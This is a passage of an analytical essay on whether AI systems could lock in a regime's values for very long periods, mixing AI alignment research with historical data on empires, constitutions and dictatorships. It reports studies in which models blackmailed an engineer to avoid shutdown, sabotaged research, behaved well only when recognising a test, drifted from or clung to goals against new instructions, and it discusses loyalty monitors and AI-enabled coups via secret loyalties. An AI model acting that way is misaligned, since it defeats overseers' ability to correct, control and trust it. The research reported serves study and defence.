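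The civilisation could try to prevent this by locking in one exact design of hedonium. Dai replies that the design might already be bad, and that the AI systems would still have to work out how to produce as much of it as possible. A bad argument might convince them, for example, that bargaining with distant civilisations they could never contact would lead to more hedonium. Dai hopes that people will one day understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI systems without such flaws, but he doesn't know how to show that this is feasible.

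*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses one family of philosophical arguments that might have this effect. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to moral values: natural selection favored our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true, so we have no good reason to trust them. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether such arguments work, but Dale and Saad point out that an AI system might change its values in response to one even if the argument fails.

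An AI system could make a similar argument about its own training, which gave it whatever values its developers rewarded. This would matter most for a system trying to do what is morally right. A system that wanted to enforce a constitution could accept that this desire had an arbitrary origin and keep enforcing it. So philosophical arguments may be less likely to change crude goals than thoughtful ones, although a system with crude goals could still make mistakes about how to achieve them, like the one about hedonium.

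Finnveden broadly agreed with Dai. He wrote that it is an open question how reliable the thinking would be in civilisations that want to keep thinking about their values. They could repeat the reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument. His best guess was that competent civilisations that wanted to get things right would probably succeed, partly because it's hard to stay wrong forever when many open-minded people have unlimited time to find the mistake. He was more pessimistic about people who felt strongly attached to their current views.

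The founders who most want their values to last forever are likely to be strongly attached to them, which is a problem for the lock-in argument because more open-minded founders would be better at catching mistakes. But open-minded founders might also change their values for good reasons.

Dai also doubted that anyone could design a filter to block every argument that might exploit a flaw in their reasoning. Finnveden answered that a regime could be "unreasonably conservative" and let none of its AI systems do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. The regime wouldn't need to recognise a dangerous argument if nobody was allowed to look for one. But it would also never discover if its original hedonium was badly designed, and it would be helpless if it met a philosophical problem it couldn't avoid. Dai eventually conceded that lock-in already seemed fairly clearly feasible to him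 for a civilisation willing to make extreme sacrifices, but Finnveden's reply doesn't show that anyone could achieve it with acceptable sacrifices.

### Why more copies do not help

Majority voting among copies works well when the copies make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each judge has a 1% chance of making a mistake of its own, and there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared flaw misleads all of them at once. If m is the chance that most of the judges make unrelated mistakes, the chance of a wrong verdict is

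1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000) × m.

More judges make m smaller but do nothing to the 1/10,000.

| Judges | Chance of a wrong verdict from unrelated mistakes alone | Chance with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.011% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.01003% |
| A million and one | practically zero | 0.01% |

After five judges, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. Resetting the judges doesn't help either, because it restores the flaw along with the values.

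A 0.01% risk adds up over many questions. If the judges had to settle one new fundamental question a year, each with the same risk, they would have an even chance of making at least one shared mistake within about 6,900 years. In practice the risk would fall if the institution found and repaired flaws, and rise if the questions became stranger.

The same arithmetic explains why extreme conservatism works. A regime that considered only ten new fundamental questions in its entire history would have about a 0.1% chance of making a shared mistake. Its reasoning would be no better, but it would have fewer opportunities to go wrong.

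An institution might do better with judges of different designs. If three designs had unrelated flaws, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling for a bad argument, a majority would fall for it only about three times in 100 million. But the designs might still share flaws, especially if they had learned from the same books or teachers. Their makers would also have to give the same values to quite different minds.

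Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise that an argument might corrupt the AI systems that test others for loyalty, since the testers may have to be exposed to it too. They suggest monitoring a system's internal computations for a change of goals, which would avoid exposing the monitor to the argument. This might catch a system that had stopped valuing pleasure, but it would probably miss Dai's example, where the systems still aim to maximise pleasure but are wrong about how to do it.

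### Agents that work for a long time

Goal drift is easiest to study in AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents in a simulated stock market. Every agent tended to drift more when the task was long, required it to adapt, and included pressure to pursue a different goal. This seemed to happen partly because agents increasingly copied patterns in the record of the task as that record grew.

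Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent's standing instructions were to make as much profit as possible for a hedge fund, but it also received news and messages from stakeholders urging it to favour companies with low emissions. It had to choose between the two. The drift score ranged from 0, if the agent had put all its money into stocks that served its goal, to 1, if it had put everything into stocks that didn't. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0 for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations.

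The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure when they started from scratch, generally drifted further than GPT-4o-mini had. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the correct goal.

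In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first 42 steps, and then the newer models took over. Most of them correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected this within ten steps.

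Some models also had the opposite problem. When Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This persistence probably has the same cause as the drift, although a founder who wanted permanence might like it. In both cases, the record of past behaviour influenced the agent more than its instructions did.

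These results support resetting AI systems often, since a fresh copy would have no corrupted record to imitate. But an AI engineer that takes over a project needs a record of its predecessor's work, and that record may be enough to pass on the drift. Testing for obedience wouldn't reliably identify which AI engineers would resist it. Qwen3-235B was among the best at following its standing instructions when a user directly contradicted them, yet it was one of the models that drifted after taking over. Results from a simulated hospital emergency room suggest that inherited drift also depends heavily on the setting.

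The agents' underlying models didn't change during any of these tests. The agents applied fixed knowledge to a growing record, so the experiments show how well they kept to an instruction but provide little evidence about whether lasting changes to a model would alter its deeper values.

### How far trained values generalise

An institution that lasted a million years would face many situations its founders never imagined, so its AI systems would have to apply their values far beyond anything in their training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied a small version of this problem. In fictional tests, its models and those of other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to behave like this. It measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests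 that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | none | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in its answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
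| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect until they included good reasons for it. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of examples with less than a twentieth as much text, even though the AI in them never faced a temptation. These conversations also produced the best overall result in a broader audit. Much of their effect came from having Claude rewrite the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

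In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. So values can carry over from one kind of situation to a very different one, which is what a lasting institution would need.

Other results are less encouraging. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on the character it was playing. Anthropic trained a later model, Sonnet 4.5, directly on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

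Even the near-zero score was partly misleading. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads this work at the same company, so both accounts come from people with access to many of the same models. The accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show both that some training generalises well and that a very similar-looking method can fail. They also admit that they don't fully understand why their best methods work, which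 is a serious gap for an institution that had to get this right before facing an unprecedented situation.

Lindsey also reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding them to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely heavily on the hope that an institution could eventually read its AI systems' goals directly. The team's shift suggests that this is hard, though not that it is impossible for an institution with centuries to work on it.

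### Whether values survive further training

An AI system that keeps learning will change internally, as today's models do when developers train them further. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefits of their methods would last through further training. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution, and trained all four with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain behaviour so that it does more of it. The three versions kept their advantage, and their behaviour continued to improve.

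But this further training rewarded harmless behaviour, which was consistent with the values the models already had. A harder test would reward a model for abandoning its values. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating. An AI that governed a civilisation might face such pressure constantly, since cruelty or deceit would sometimes be the easiest way to complete its tasks.

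AI systems might be able to repair each other's values if those values slip. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, Anthropic notes that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also had benchmarks that measured each problem, and would have had none for a flaw that neither they nor any human had noticed.

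Unwanted traits can be hard to remove even when developers know about them. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had acquired during such training, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. These two traits came largely from the older model. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, but leaving the questions out did not.

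If traits pass so easily from one generation of AI systems to the next, founders might be able to preserve the values they want through many replacements. But they might also unknowingly pass on a flaw that every later generation would share, which would make Dai's scenario more likely.

In *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, Amaral and Aschheim (2025) suggest that as models approach AGI, their goals and preferences will naturally become stable and resistant to outside influence. They trained four small models to act as a cautious scientist and measured how consistently each refused requests under different kinds of persuasion. In one model, the score rose from about 47% to 64% within 20 training steps, but drifted back towards its starting point by step 75. In another, it rose from about 17% to over 80%, though part of that rise may only reflect more frequent disclaimers. The models were tiny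 and the training runs very short, so the results provide little support for the hypothesis, though they do show that a trained character can appear quickly without lasting.

### What today's models can and cannot show

Developers build today's models to be useful and to compete with other companies' models. A regime that cared only about stability might instead slow its models down, forbid them to consider new ideas or spend decades testing each one. If the values of today's models drift, models built for stability might still keep theirs. But the drift would show that intelligence and good behaviour in tests don't guarantee stable values.

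Good results also prove little about very long periods. Menon and colleagues ran each stock-market experiment ten times. An agent that drifts in 26% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no drift in ten. To show with similar confidence that a system's yearly risk of drifting was below one in a million, researchers would need about three million years of operation without drift. They could run three million copies for a year each, but the copies would share the same flaws, and none would run for more than a year, so the test could miss drift that appears only after centuries of learning.

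Sceptics like Miller should become less confident if an experiment showed that an AI system could learn continuously for years, master subjects that forced it to replace its basic concepts, and keep its original goals even when its training rewarded it for giving them up. The evidence would be stronger if several different designs could do this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which could help researchers make such a test as hard as possible.

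Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman should become less confident if values kept changing in AI systems whose designers had done everything they could to prevent it, despite close supervision and frequent resets. It would be especially important if very different systems, as they learned, all moved towards the same new values, because that would suggest that only a regime that stopped its AI systems from thinking could keep the values it started with.

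Researchers could test Dai's worry more directly by having some AI systems search for false arguments that change other systems' decisions, then trying the successful arguments on systems of many different designs. If each argument worked on only one or two designs, a panel of judges with different designs would catch most of them. If the same arguments worked on nearly all designs, adding judges would give a regime very little protection, and it would have to either risk its values or refuse to think about them.

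## What the lifespans of past regimes and constitutions show

Nobody has observed an AI system keep its values for even a century. The only long record of regimes trying to last is human history, which contains no permanent empire or dictatorship. This record seems to favour sceptics of permanent lock-in, although it covers only regimes run by people. It can still show how likely regimes have been to fall, whether that risk declines as they age, and whether the ones that lasted kept their values.

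### Empires and premodern states

In 2011 the scientist Samuel Arbesman examined the lifespans of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their hazard rate seemed constant, meaning that an empire that had stood for 200 years was about as likely to fall in the next year as one that had stood for 20.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same pattern in 168 empires from the past five thousand years, which lasted 298 years on average. If the hazard is constant, half of them should have ended by about 69% of that average, or 207 years. The actual median was 210. The fit is close, and a statistical test found no significant departure from a constant hazard, though the test was lenient because Ciliberti took the average from the same data. Ciliberti suggests that long experience gives an empire no lasting advantage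 because its rivals keep adapting too.

Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, disagree about the early years. They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age, to 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, and a few states have lasted for millennia. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much past 100, according to *Why Civilizations Collapse* (2024), a summary of the study.

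Suggested causes of this ageing include exhausted soil, growing inequality and the rising cost of running a complex society. Droughts and invasions matter too, but Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that they are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) recounts that the Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through four crises between about 700 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time.

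Seshat, a second database of 291 societies, shows the same rise and levelling off. It isn't an entirely independent check, because Luke Kemp drew on it when he compiled the first database. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) counted a government as a state only if its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. This rule leaves out conquests that fell apart when the conqueror died, so it may make young states look safer than they were. Kemp also left out cases whose dates or status were too uncertain, including Elam, in ancient Iran, and Venice. Both are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data.

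So the choice of cases strongly affects the shortest and longest lifespans in the range. The findings are more consistent for states that have already lasted two centuries. Their risk of ending stays roughly constant, and none of these studies finds that it keeps falling.

### Constitutions

A written constitution is an explicit attempt to bind later generations, and it usually fails quickly. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 constitutions that independent countries had adopted since 1789. The average lifespan was 17 years, half had ended by age 18, and only about a fifth could be expected to reach 50. Just 14 of about 900 constitutions had reached 100 by 2014, according to *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014). That count somewhat understates how long constitutions can last, since many were less than a century old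 and still in force.

The risk for constitutions, unlike the risk for states, seems to fall with age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) gives figures from the same researchers' later book. The yearly risk peaks at about 27 in 1,000 when a constitution is 15 years old, then falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age 50. An earlier draft found two peaks, near ages 10 and 35, so exactly how the risk changes with age is uncertain.

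This fall is much too slow for permanence, which requires a hazard that falls faster than 1/t. A hazard falling as 1/t would drop from 27 in 1,000 at age 15 to about 8 in 1,000 at age 50. If the hazard stayed at 20 in 1,000, half of the constitutions still in force at age 50 would be gone within another 35 years.

The fall in risk may not mean that any constitution became safer. Elkins and his co-authors estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, while one that is hard to amend has a 13% chance. Suppose a group starts with equal numbers of both, and each kind has a constant risk, about 0.7% a year for the first and 4.1% for the second. The group's average risk would drop from 2.4% to 1.2% after 50 years because most of the fragile constitutions would have gone, even though the risk to each survivor would not have changed.

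The argument for lock-in escape velocity requires individual regimes to become safer, which group averages can't show, because fragile regimes fall first. This sorting should also make old states look safer than young ones. Scheffer and colleagues instead found that states' risk of ending rose over their first two centuries, which makes the ageing they report more credible, unless their choice of cases explains it.

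### Modern autocracies

The standard data on dictatorships since the Second World War come from *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, which catalogues 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It records each regime's end even if no democracy followed, and about half of the regime changes replaced one autocracy with another.

Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, examined all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that those born of violent social revolution, such as those in Russia, China, Cuba and Vietnam, were especially durable. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, report that 71% of revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the others. Revolutionary regimes' yearly risk of breaking down was barely a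 fifth as high.

*The Durability of Revolutionary Regimes* gives four reasons. The revolutionaries destroy independent centres of power, build a strong ruling party, make themselves nearly immune to coups and become better able to repress opposition. In Russia, for example, the Bolsheviks dispossessed the landowners, crushed the Church's independence and built a new army under party control, which left nobody else with the means to replace them. Selection may also explain part of the difference, because weak or divided revolutionaries usually lost the war and never founded a regime.

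The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century had very different lifespans. Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany after 12 years and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia after four. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991. North Korea, founded in 1948, has outlasted it and has passed power from father to son twice. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the fall of such regimes to some combination of foreign enemies, resistance at home and succession problems.

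Outsiders have been bad at predicting when regimes will collapse. George Anderson, a former Canadian official, recalls that most specialists considered the Soviet regime old and corrupt, but few expected it to disappear. Similarly, Ciliberti found that empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their full size and stayed there until they collapsed. A regime's apparent strength is therefore poor evidence that its risk of collapse is low.

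### Names that outlast their values

Anyone who measures the lifespans of regimes has to decide when each one ended, and historians don't do this consistently. Kemp's data can record an end when a society collapses, when Rome changes from a republic to an empire, or when one Chinese dynasty replaces another. Ciliberti's data treat the Roman Empire as one empire lasting over a thousand years, but count each Chinese dynasty separately. Yet a new dynasty might keep the old officials, examinations and philosophy, while Rome still counts as one empire even though it changed its official religion.

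A constitution can also last for a longer or shorter time than the regime or values behind it. The constitution that General Pinochet's dictatorship gave Chile in 1980 remained in force, heavily amended, after the country became a democracy. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 but was under authoritarian rule for most of that time. The United States still has its constitution of 1789, which originally protected slavery and now forbids it.

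Most of the oldest institutions are not states. The Catholic Church has existed for nearly two thousand years, and Roman law, as Justinian's scholars compiled it in the sixth century, still shapes the civil codes of much of Europe and Latin America. But the values of both have changed a great deal. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone should be free to choose a religion, and in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a human right. Modern civil codes keep many Roman ideas about contracts but have dropped the law of slavery.

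Some beliefs have lasted, however. Catholics still recite a creed from the fourth century, which generations of people who often disagreed have handed down with no error correction beyond copying and argument. This supports the case for lock-in, since it suggests that a small core of doctrine can survive for a very long time when an institution's members care enough about it, but it is weaker evidence that a ruler could preserve a whole way of governing.

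Survivors are also easier to notice than failures. Suppose 1,000 religious movements had begun two thousand years ago, each with the average empire's risk of ending, about 0.34% a year. About one would still exist today. It would look extraordinarily durable, even though it had faced the same risk as the others and survived by luck. We therefore can't infer much about a church's risk of ending from its age unless we know how many similar movements disappeared.

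Tim Lenton, another of Scheffer's co-authors, says that some societies came through crises and lived much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". The finding about amendments fits this. If states often have to change to survive, then statistics on how long they last will overstate how long their values last. The statistics can also understate it, when a conqueror adopts the values of the conquered people. To study value lock-in, researchers would need a record of what rulers actually believed and enforced, and none of these databases contains one.

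### Whether death and succession change regimes

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes change their ideology mainly when one leader succeeds another. A dictator can force everyone to profess his ideology, but he can't be sure that the next leader will believe it. The two largest communist states fit this account. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released huge numbers of prisoners and denounced his rule. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping opened China to private business. On Caplan's view, a ruler who never died would remove the best chance of reform. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years.

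Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, used a database of political leaders to estimate how much ageing shortens dictators' rule. His statistical model separated the effect of a leader's age from other influences on the chance of losing power. Dictators lasted about 12 years on average, and he estimated that they would last only about four years longer if they didn't age. New dictators are in great danger from rivals. The danger falls as they get rid of those rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Relatively few dictators die of natural causes while in power. Most are removed by ambitious people around them, and an ageless dictator would still face that threat.

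Chinese emperors seem to confirm this. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, studied their reigns from 221 BCE to 1911 CE and found that reigns ended at a constant rate, and half were over within 10 years. If old age had been the main reason reigns ended, the rate should have risen as emperors grew older. At the observed rate, a dynasty that lasted 300 years would have had about 20 emperors, so it must have survived most of its successions.

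Modern dictatorships usually survive a leader's death too. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2012 (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). The regime was still intact a year later in 87% of them.

These findings concern a different question from Caplan's. Stalin's death counts as a case where the regime survived, because the Communist Party stayed in power for another 38 years, yet millions of people's lives changed. Data on who holds power don't record the kind of change Caplan has in mind, so he could be right about ideology even if Sandberg is right about tenure.

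Sandberg's figure of four extra years without ageing also depends on the other dangers staying as they are. If the risks are constant over time, an average of 12 years means a total risk of about 8.3% a year, and an average of 16 years without ageing means 6.3%, so ageing accounts for about 2.1%. If a dictator had already eliminated nine tenths of the other dangers, such as overthrow by his colleagues, he would last about 37 years on average with ageing and about 160 without it. Removing ageing would then add more than 120 years instead of four.

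One reader of Sandberg's analysis worried less about the average dictator than about exceptional ones. If 2% of ageless dictators could hold their countries for a thousand years, the existing data would probably not reveal it, because none of the dictators in it was ageless. Old age may also be becoming more important. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

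### How much the record can measure

The table shows the main findings as yearly risks, assuming each group's risk stays constant. The figures for autocracies are calculated from the shares that survived 30 years.

| Kind of regime | Yearly risk of ending | Half gone after | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies not born of revolution | 5.5% | 13 years | practically zero |
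| Constitutions that have reached age 50 | 2% | 35 more years | about 1 in 500 million |
| Revolutionary autocracies | 1.1% | 61 years | about 1 in 90,000 |
| Empires | 0.34% | 207 years | about 1 in 29 |

For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its average risk of ending would have to be nearly 5,000 times lower than that of an empire, and more than 16,000 times lower than that of a revolutionary autocracy. Revolutionaries who destroyed every rival institution they could find reduced their risk about fivefold. Anyone who predicts a million-year regime needs to explain what would produce a so much larger reduction.

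But the record can't show that such an improvement is impossible. The lifespans of Ciliberti's empires add up to about 50,000 years. If a historian found a special kind of empire with the same total and no collapses, statisticians could say with 95% confidence only that its yearly risk of collapse was below about 1 in 17,000. A regime with a risk of 1 in 17,000 would have an even chance of collapsing within 12,000 years. So even a perfect record of this length could not distinguish a regime that would last 12,000 years from one that would last a million.

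Regimes often fall together, so their lifespans provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would. Several Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed within a few decades of 1177 BCE, and the Second World War destroyed several dictatorships at once.

If an AI-run regime's hazard (its yearly risk of collapse) rose with age, as it did for premodern states in their first two centuries, its founders' early success would be a misleading sign of how long it would last. If the hazard were constant, the regime's age would not help predict when it would collapse. The regime could be permanent only if its hazard declined quickly, and historians have not found that pattern in any large group of states. The closest match is constitutions, whose hazard declines slowly, perhaps entirely because the weak ones fail early.

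The historical record gives the sceptics a good starting point. Without other information about a new regime, we should expect it to end within a few centuries and be surprised if it lasted a thousand years. But that estimate reflects all the causes that have ended past regimes, including coups, peasant revolts and conquest by stronger neighbours. A regime that faced none of these would fall outside the group the statistics describe, so the record would leave open whether it could last a million years.

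## Whether AI enforcement removes the causes of past collapse

Many past regimes fell because soldiers, officials or citizens stopped obeying them, and others fell to foreign armies. AI could replace most of the people whose obedience mattered, and might make one country's army unbeatable. Whether a regime could then last indefinitely depends on why people used to obey and whether replacing them creates new ways for it to fall.

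### How rules hold when nobody stands above the ruler

In June 1215 English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, a charter that limited his power over them. No court or police force could make a king comply, so the charter allowed 25 barons to seize his castles if he broke it. About ten weeks later the Pope annulled the charter at John's request, and civil war followed.

Modern rulers have nobody above them either, yet many keep to their constitutions. They do so where the constitution is self-enforcing, meaning that its rules hold because those able to break them have no motive or no chance to do so. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. A president who cancels an election can probably survive the anger of one region or party, but not of all of them together. Each group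 will risk resisting only if it expects the others to join in, and groups with different interests find it hard to agree on when to act. Democracy is stable if officials expect to lose more than they gain by breaking its limits.

Obedience to a dictator depends on expectations too. Suppose a dictator has ten army divisions and will fall if six of them refuse orders together. A commander who refuses alone will be killed. If each commander expects the other nine to obey, all ten will obey, even if they all hate the dictator, but if each expects the others to refuse, they will all refuse and the dictator will fall. Either pattern can sustain itself, but a rumour may be enough to shift the army from one to the other. This may be partly why specialists rarely predict a collapse.

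An institution can also change the conditions that keep it going. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, call an institution self-reinforcing if its effects let it withstand larger shocks over time, and self-undermining if they leave it vulnerable to smaller ones. People may behave the same way while an institution weakens, so a long decline can look like a sudden crisis.

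Their main example compares medieval Genoa and Venice, two trading cities with rival clans. In Genoa, the main clans kept the peace because each feared the other's soldiers. Peace brought trade, but trade made control of the city more valuable, so the clans fortified their districts and recruited private followings. While the Holy Roman Emperor threatened Genoa, the clans still had a reason to cooperate. When wars in Germany distracted him in 1164, civil war broke out in Genoa.

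In 1194 the Genoese began hiring a podestà, an outsider who governed for a year with his own soldiers and judges. If one clan tried to seize the city, he would join the others against it. The clans believed this because he received his pay at the end of his term, and a clan that had taken control would have no reason to pay him. The arrangement worked for a while, but the clans kept arming, and eventually no podestà could contain them.

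The Venetian clans shared out offices and profits, and chose their leader, the doge, through rounds of lots and nominations that no family could control. Each clan expected the others to unite against any clan that used force, so private armies were of little use. The clans therefore grew weaker, which made the system harder to overthrow. Greif and Laitin conclude that an institution will eventually fail unless it reinforces itself at least weakly, a condition that an AI-enforced regime would also have to meet.

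### An army that cannot refuse

Suppose the dictator with ten divisions replaces five of them with AI systems that are loyal to him and fight just as well. The five remaining human commanders can no longer reach the six refusals needed to bring him down, so none of them has any reason to try. The dictator is safe from mutiny even though half his army is still human. This check on rulers could therefore disappear long before AI can do every job in the state.

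In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants, but AI systems loyal to a single leader could do their work. Someone could also give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve the state until the coup. Or a few senior people could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

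A ruler with such an army would also have less need to bargain. According to *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, a self-enforcing constitution must set clear public limits on the ruler, benefit both the ruler and the citizens who agree to it, and serve all the politically important groups. Groups are politically important largely because a ruler needs their help or fears their resistance. If AI systems did all the fighting and administration, a ruler could break even clear, public promises to everyone else.

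But a dictator would depend on whoever built his AI systems. A general planning a coup has to sound out other officers, any of whom might betray him, whereas an engineer who planted a secret loyalty in the model that ran every division might need no accomplices. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying critical ones from several independent suppliers. A dictator could take the same precautions, but the suppliers might conspire against him. Until he could trust AI systems to build and inspect their own replacements, he would face the danger of a coup from AI developers instead of army officers.

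### Four causes of collapse

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four reasons why governments have been unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, changes in technology or society, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete, but they use it to argue that past instability is weak evidence against future stability, because AI might remove each cause.

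Foreign intervention can be conquest, as when the Spanish and their native allies destroyed the Aztec empire about a century after it was founded. It can also work by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

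To remove this cause completely, AI would have to help one power dominate the world. An unbeatable defence would prevent conquest but wouldn't stop a regime's officials from envying life abroad, unless those officials were AI systems that didn't care. A world government has been technologically feasible for only a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about whether one could arise. But 80,000 Hours points out that a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and very roughly estimates the chance of all three at below 1%. For example, three steps with a 20% chance each would give a combined chance of 0.8%.

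Supply chains might give outsiders another way to intervene. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries. A regime that still needed imported chips would be vulnerable to an embargo even if nobody could invade it.

Ageing and death look easier to remove as causes of collapse, but only if AI does the ruling or medicine keeps the ruler alive. AI systems don't age, and backup copies make assassination pointless. A mortal dictator with an AI army would still age and die, and the army could make the succession more violent, because whoever controlled its systems on the day he died would inherit all his power at once.

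New technology has often favoured new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if civilisation ran out of important things to invent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant coalition could be safe from it much sooner. If the coalition already had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, a new invention that suited a weak faction's values would hardly let that faction overpower the coalition.

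The years before such dominance could be unusually unstable. AI systems could think much faster than people, and if wars and shifts of power sped up with them, human leaders would live through far more turmoil each year. If events moved ten times as fast, the average empire's yearly risk of ending would rise from 0.34% to 3.4%, giving it a 50% chance of ending within about 20 years. Finnveden and his co-authors think this gives leaders a reason to invest heavily in stability, since they might need it just to hold power for a normal human lifetime.

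Internal rebellions usually need the regime's own supporters to join in or stand aside, and AI systems that kept the values their makers gave them would do neither. A rebellion might still succeed even if all the regime's supporters stayed loyal, unless the regime were far stronger than its population. AI could provide that strength through weapons, surveillance and lie detection. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that new technology might also help people share information and organise resistance, though it would help them less if the regime controlled the networks.

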